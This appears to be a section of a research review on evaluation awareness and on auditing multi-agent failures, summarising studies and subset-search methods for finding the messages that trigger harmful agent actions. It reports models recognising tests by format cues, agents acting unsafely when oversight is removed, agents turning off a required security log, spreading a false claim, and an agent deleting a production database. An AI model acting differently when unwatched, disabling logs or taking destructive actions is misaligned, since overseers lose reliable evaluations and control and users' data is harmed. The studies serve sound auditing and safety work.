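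Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found a similar reliance on format in six models of up to about 14 billion parameters. When models with fewer than 5 billion parameters explained why a prompt looked like a test, over 90 percent of their reasons concerned its format or artificial details such as invented names. The share was about 60 percent for models of around 12 billion parameters, and many of their other reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or a known benchmark. The models' explanations may not describe how they reached their answers.

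The same study used gradients, which require access to the model's weights, to measure how much each token contributed to the answer "test". The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution in the smaller of two Phi-3 models and about 45 percent in the larger. A program then replaced phrases that suggested a test with phrases that suggested real use. This changed the answer for 48 percent of 200 prompts on average across the six models. Combining the rewording with a change to the models' internal activations raised the figure to about 70 percent.

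A model's statements about a prompt may not match its behaviour, so Nayan and colleagues added single sentences to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0 percent without an added sentence, 13.2 percent with a sentence saying that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent with one saying that the situation was real. Because the sentence about a real situation reduced compliance at least as much, the lower rate with the grader sentence is not clear evidence that the models were behaving well for a test.

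Signs of supervision can have a larger effect on agents. *AURA-Eval* (2026) changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When it removed oversight, 52 percent of the cases in which an agent had acted safely became unsafe. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was one in five. In one scenario, agents were asked to send customers' names, emails and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. Without oversight, most models stopped treating this as a risk, although the data had not changed.

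An experiment that varies two features in every combination tests all four subsets of two units. Subset search becomes useful when there are more candidates. Ten suspicious features, such as answer letters, invented names or a formal heading, have 1,024 combinations. If the behaviour is monotone, binary search needs at most ten tests to find a pair of features that is enough to trigger it. The search would also show an auditor without access to the weights which features matter in a particular prompt.

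Such a search should replace features instead of deleting text. A multiple-choice layout runs through the whole prompt, so the auditor would remove it by rewriting the question as a casual message. Deletion also creates a problem because a short fragment may look like a test only because nobody would normally send it. Testing random fragments of the same length would reveal this. The auditor should not rely on monotonicity, because Singh and Chaudhary found phrases that push the answer towards real use and could cancel the effect of other cues.

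### Conversations and actions of agents

An agent's mistake can depend on a message from many steps earlier, or on several messages that look harmless on their own. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) applies a closely related search to conversations between agents. The method starts from a recorded decision, such as turning off a security log, and searches for messages that are enough to support the decision and for messages whose removal stops it.

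One method measures support for a harmful action by how much more likely the model is to take it than a harmless alternative. One search starts with all the messages removed and restores each one as long as support stays low. The messages left out form a set whose removal should prevent the action. A second search adds messages until support returns and then drops the unnecessary ones, leaving a trigger. The method then tests every combination within a shortlist of at most eight messages. Calculating support normally requires access to the model's probabilities, so the method is not fully black-box.

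Chidichimo first tested the method on 1,670 constructed conversations with planted messages. The deciding agent broke the rules in 93 percent of cases with all messages present and in 6 percent after the method removed messages. It still broke them in 45 percent of cases when only the most necessary message was removed, and in 88 percent when the same number of messages was removed at random. The difference was largest when messages repeated each other. With three interchangeable messages, the agent still broke the rules 99 percent of the time after the most necessary one was removed, as a leave-one-out test would predict.

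The method was better at stopping violations than at identifying the messages that caused them. On tasks that Chidichimo had not used to develop it, it identified exactly the planted messages for 65 percent of interchangeable pairs and 62 percent of pairs that only worked together. It did not fully identify any of the four triples that only worked together. When messages only work together, removing one stops the action, so a successful removal does not prove that the method has found the others.

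Repetition was also common when agents wrote their own messages. In a simulated software project, agents made 2,400 decisions and turned off the required log in 503 of them. Chidichimo could analyse 485 of these violations and classified 61 percent as redundant, meaning that different messages could each support the decision. Removing the most necessary message in these redundant cases left 93 percent of the violations in place. An auditor who deletes one message at a time would therefore miss the cause of most of the redundant violations.

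In another experiment, closer to a black-box audit, some agents had falsely claimed that a meeting participant was travelling all week, and others had believed them. Chidichimo used an open Llama model to choose which messages to remove, then asked the original agents, which were available only through hosted services, the question again. Across 220 cases, false answers fell from 58 to 2 percent and correct answers rose from 18 to 80 percent. When the same number of messages was removed at random, 41 percent of answers were still false. Unlike in the simulated choice of skills, the substitute model predicted the real agents' behaviour well, perhaps because the false claim was explicit and agents had repeated it many times.

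Removing messages can also disrupt good decisions. In recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to vote out hidden impostors, correct votes against a particular impostor fell from 92 to 54 percent when the method removed messages. An action may therefore stop when a message is removed even if nothing was wrong with the message.

These tests also change only what the deciding agent reads. The other messages stay as they were, including any replies to a deleted one. The result explains the final decision, but it does not show what would have happened if nobody had sent the deleted message. The auditor has to rerun the agents from that point to find out.

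In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) reran agents to test a suspected cause rather than search for one. They built 108 offline copies of reported incidents, each with a control that lacks only the feature blamed in the report. In one incident, Replit's coding agent had deleted a customer's production database, and the report blamed the use of one database for both development and the live site. In the copy, running the software's tests erases the production data, and current models erased it this way in about half of the sessions. In the control, which gives the tests a temporary database, the production data survived all 15 sessions.

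Across all the copies, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with at most 1 percent in the controls. This is strong evidence that the blamed features matter in these copies. It does not show that these features were the only cause of the original incidents, because the researchers could not see the companies' logs and had to fill in missing details.

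*TrajAudit* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error in a failed coding task, which is the first step where a different action, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have led to success. This error shows when the run went wrong, whereas a minimal trigger is the part of the agent's input that led to the wrong action.

An auditor can combine the two. Once the harmful step is known, the auditor takes everything the agent had read up to that point, treats each message, and each tool call with its result, as one unit, and asks only for the next action. Each call then takes seconds because the whole task isn't repeated. If the behaviour is monotone, finding two responsible messages among 200 takes at most 18 tests. Each test still needs several calls, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) gave agents the same input three times in each of 192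 situations, and in 14 of them the chosen action varied. In the same study, delaying another agent's message until after the decision lowered the violation rate by 21.1 percentage points, to 1.7 percent, which is far too large a drop for such variation to explain.

Wang and colleagues also edited sessions at the first harmful step. One edit removed the harm in 118 of 208 harmful sessions. The other 90 would be good candidates for a subset search, which could show whether the action had several separate causes.
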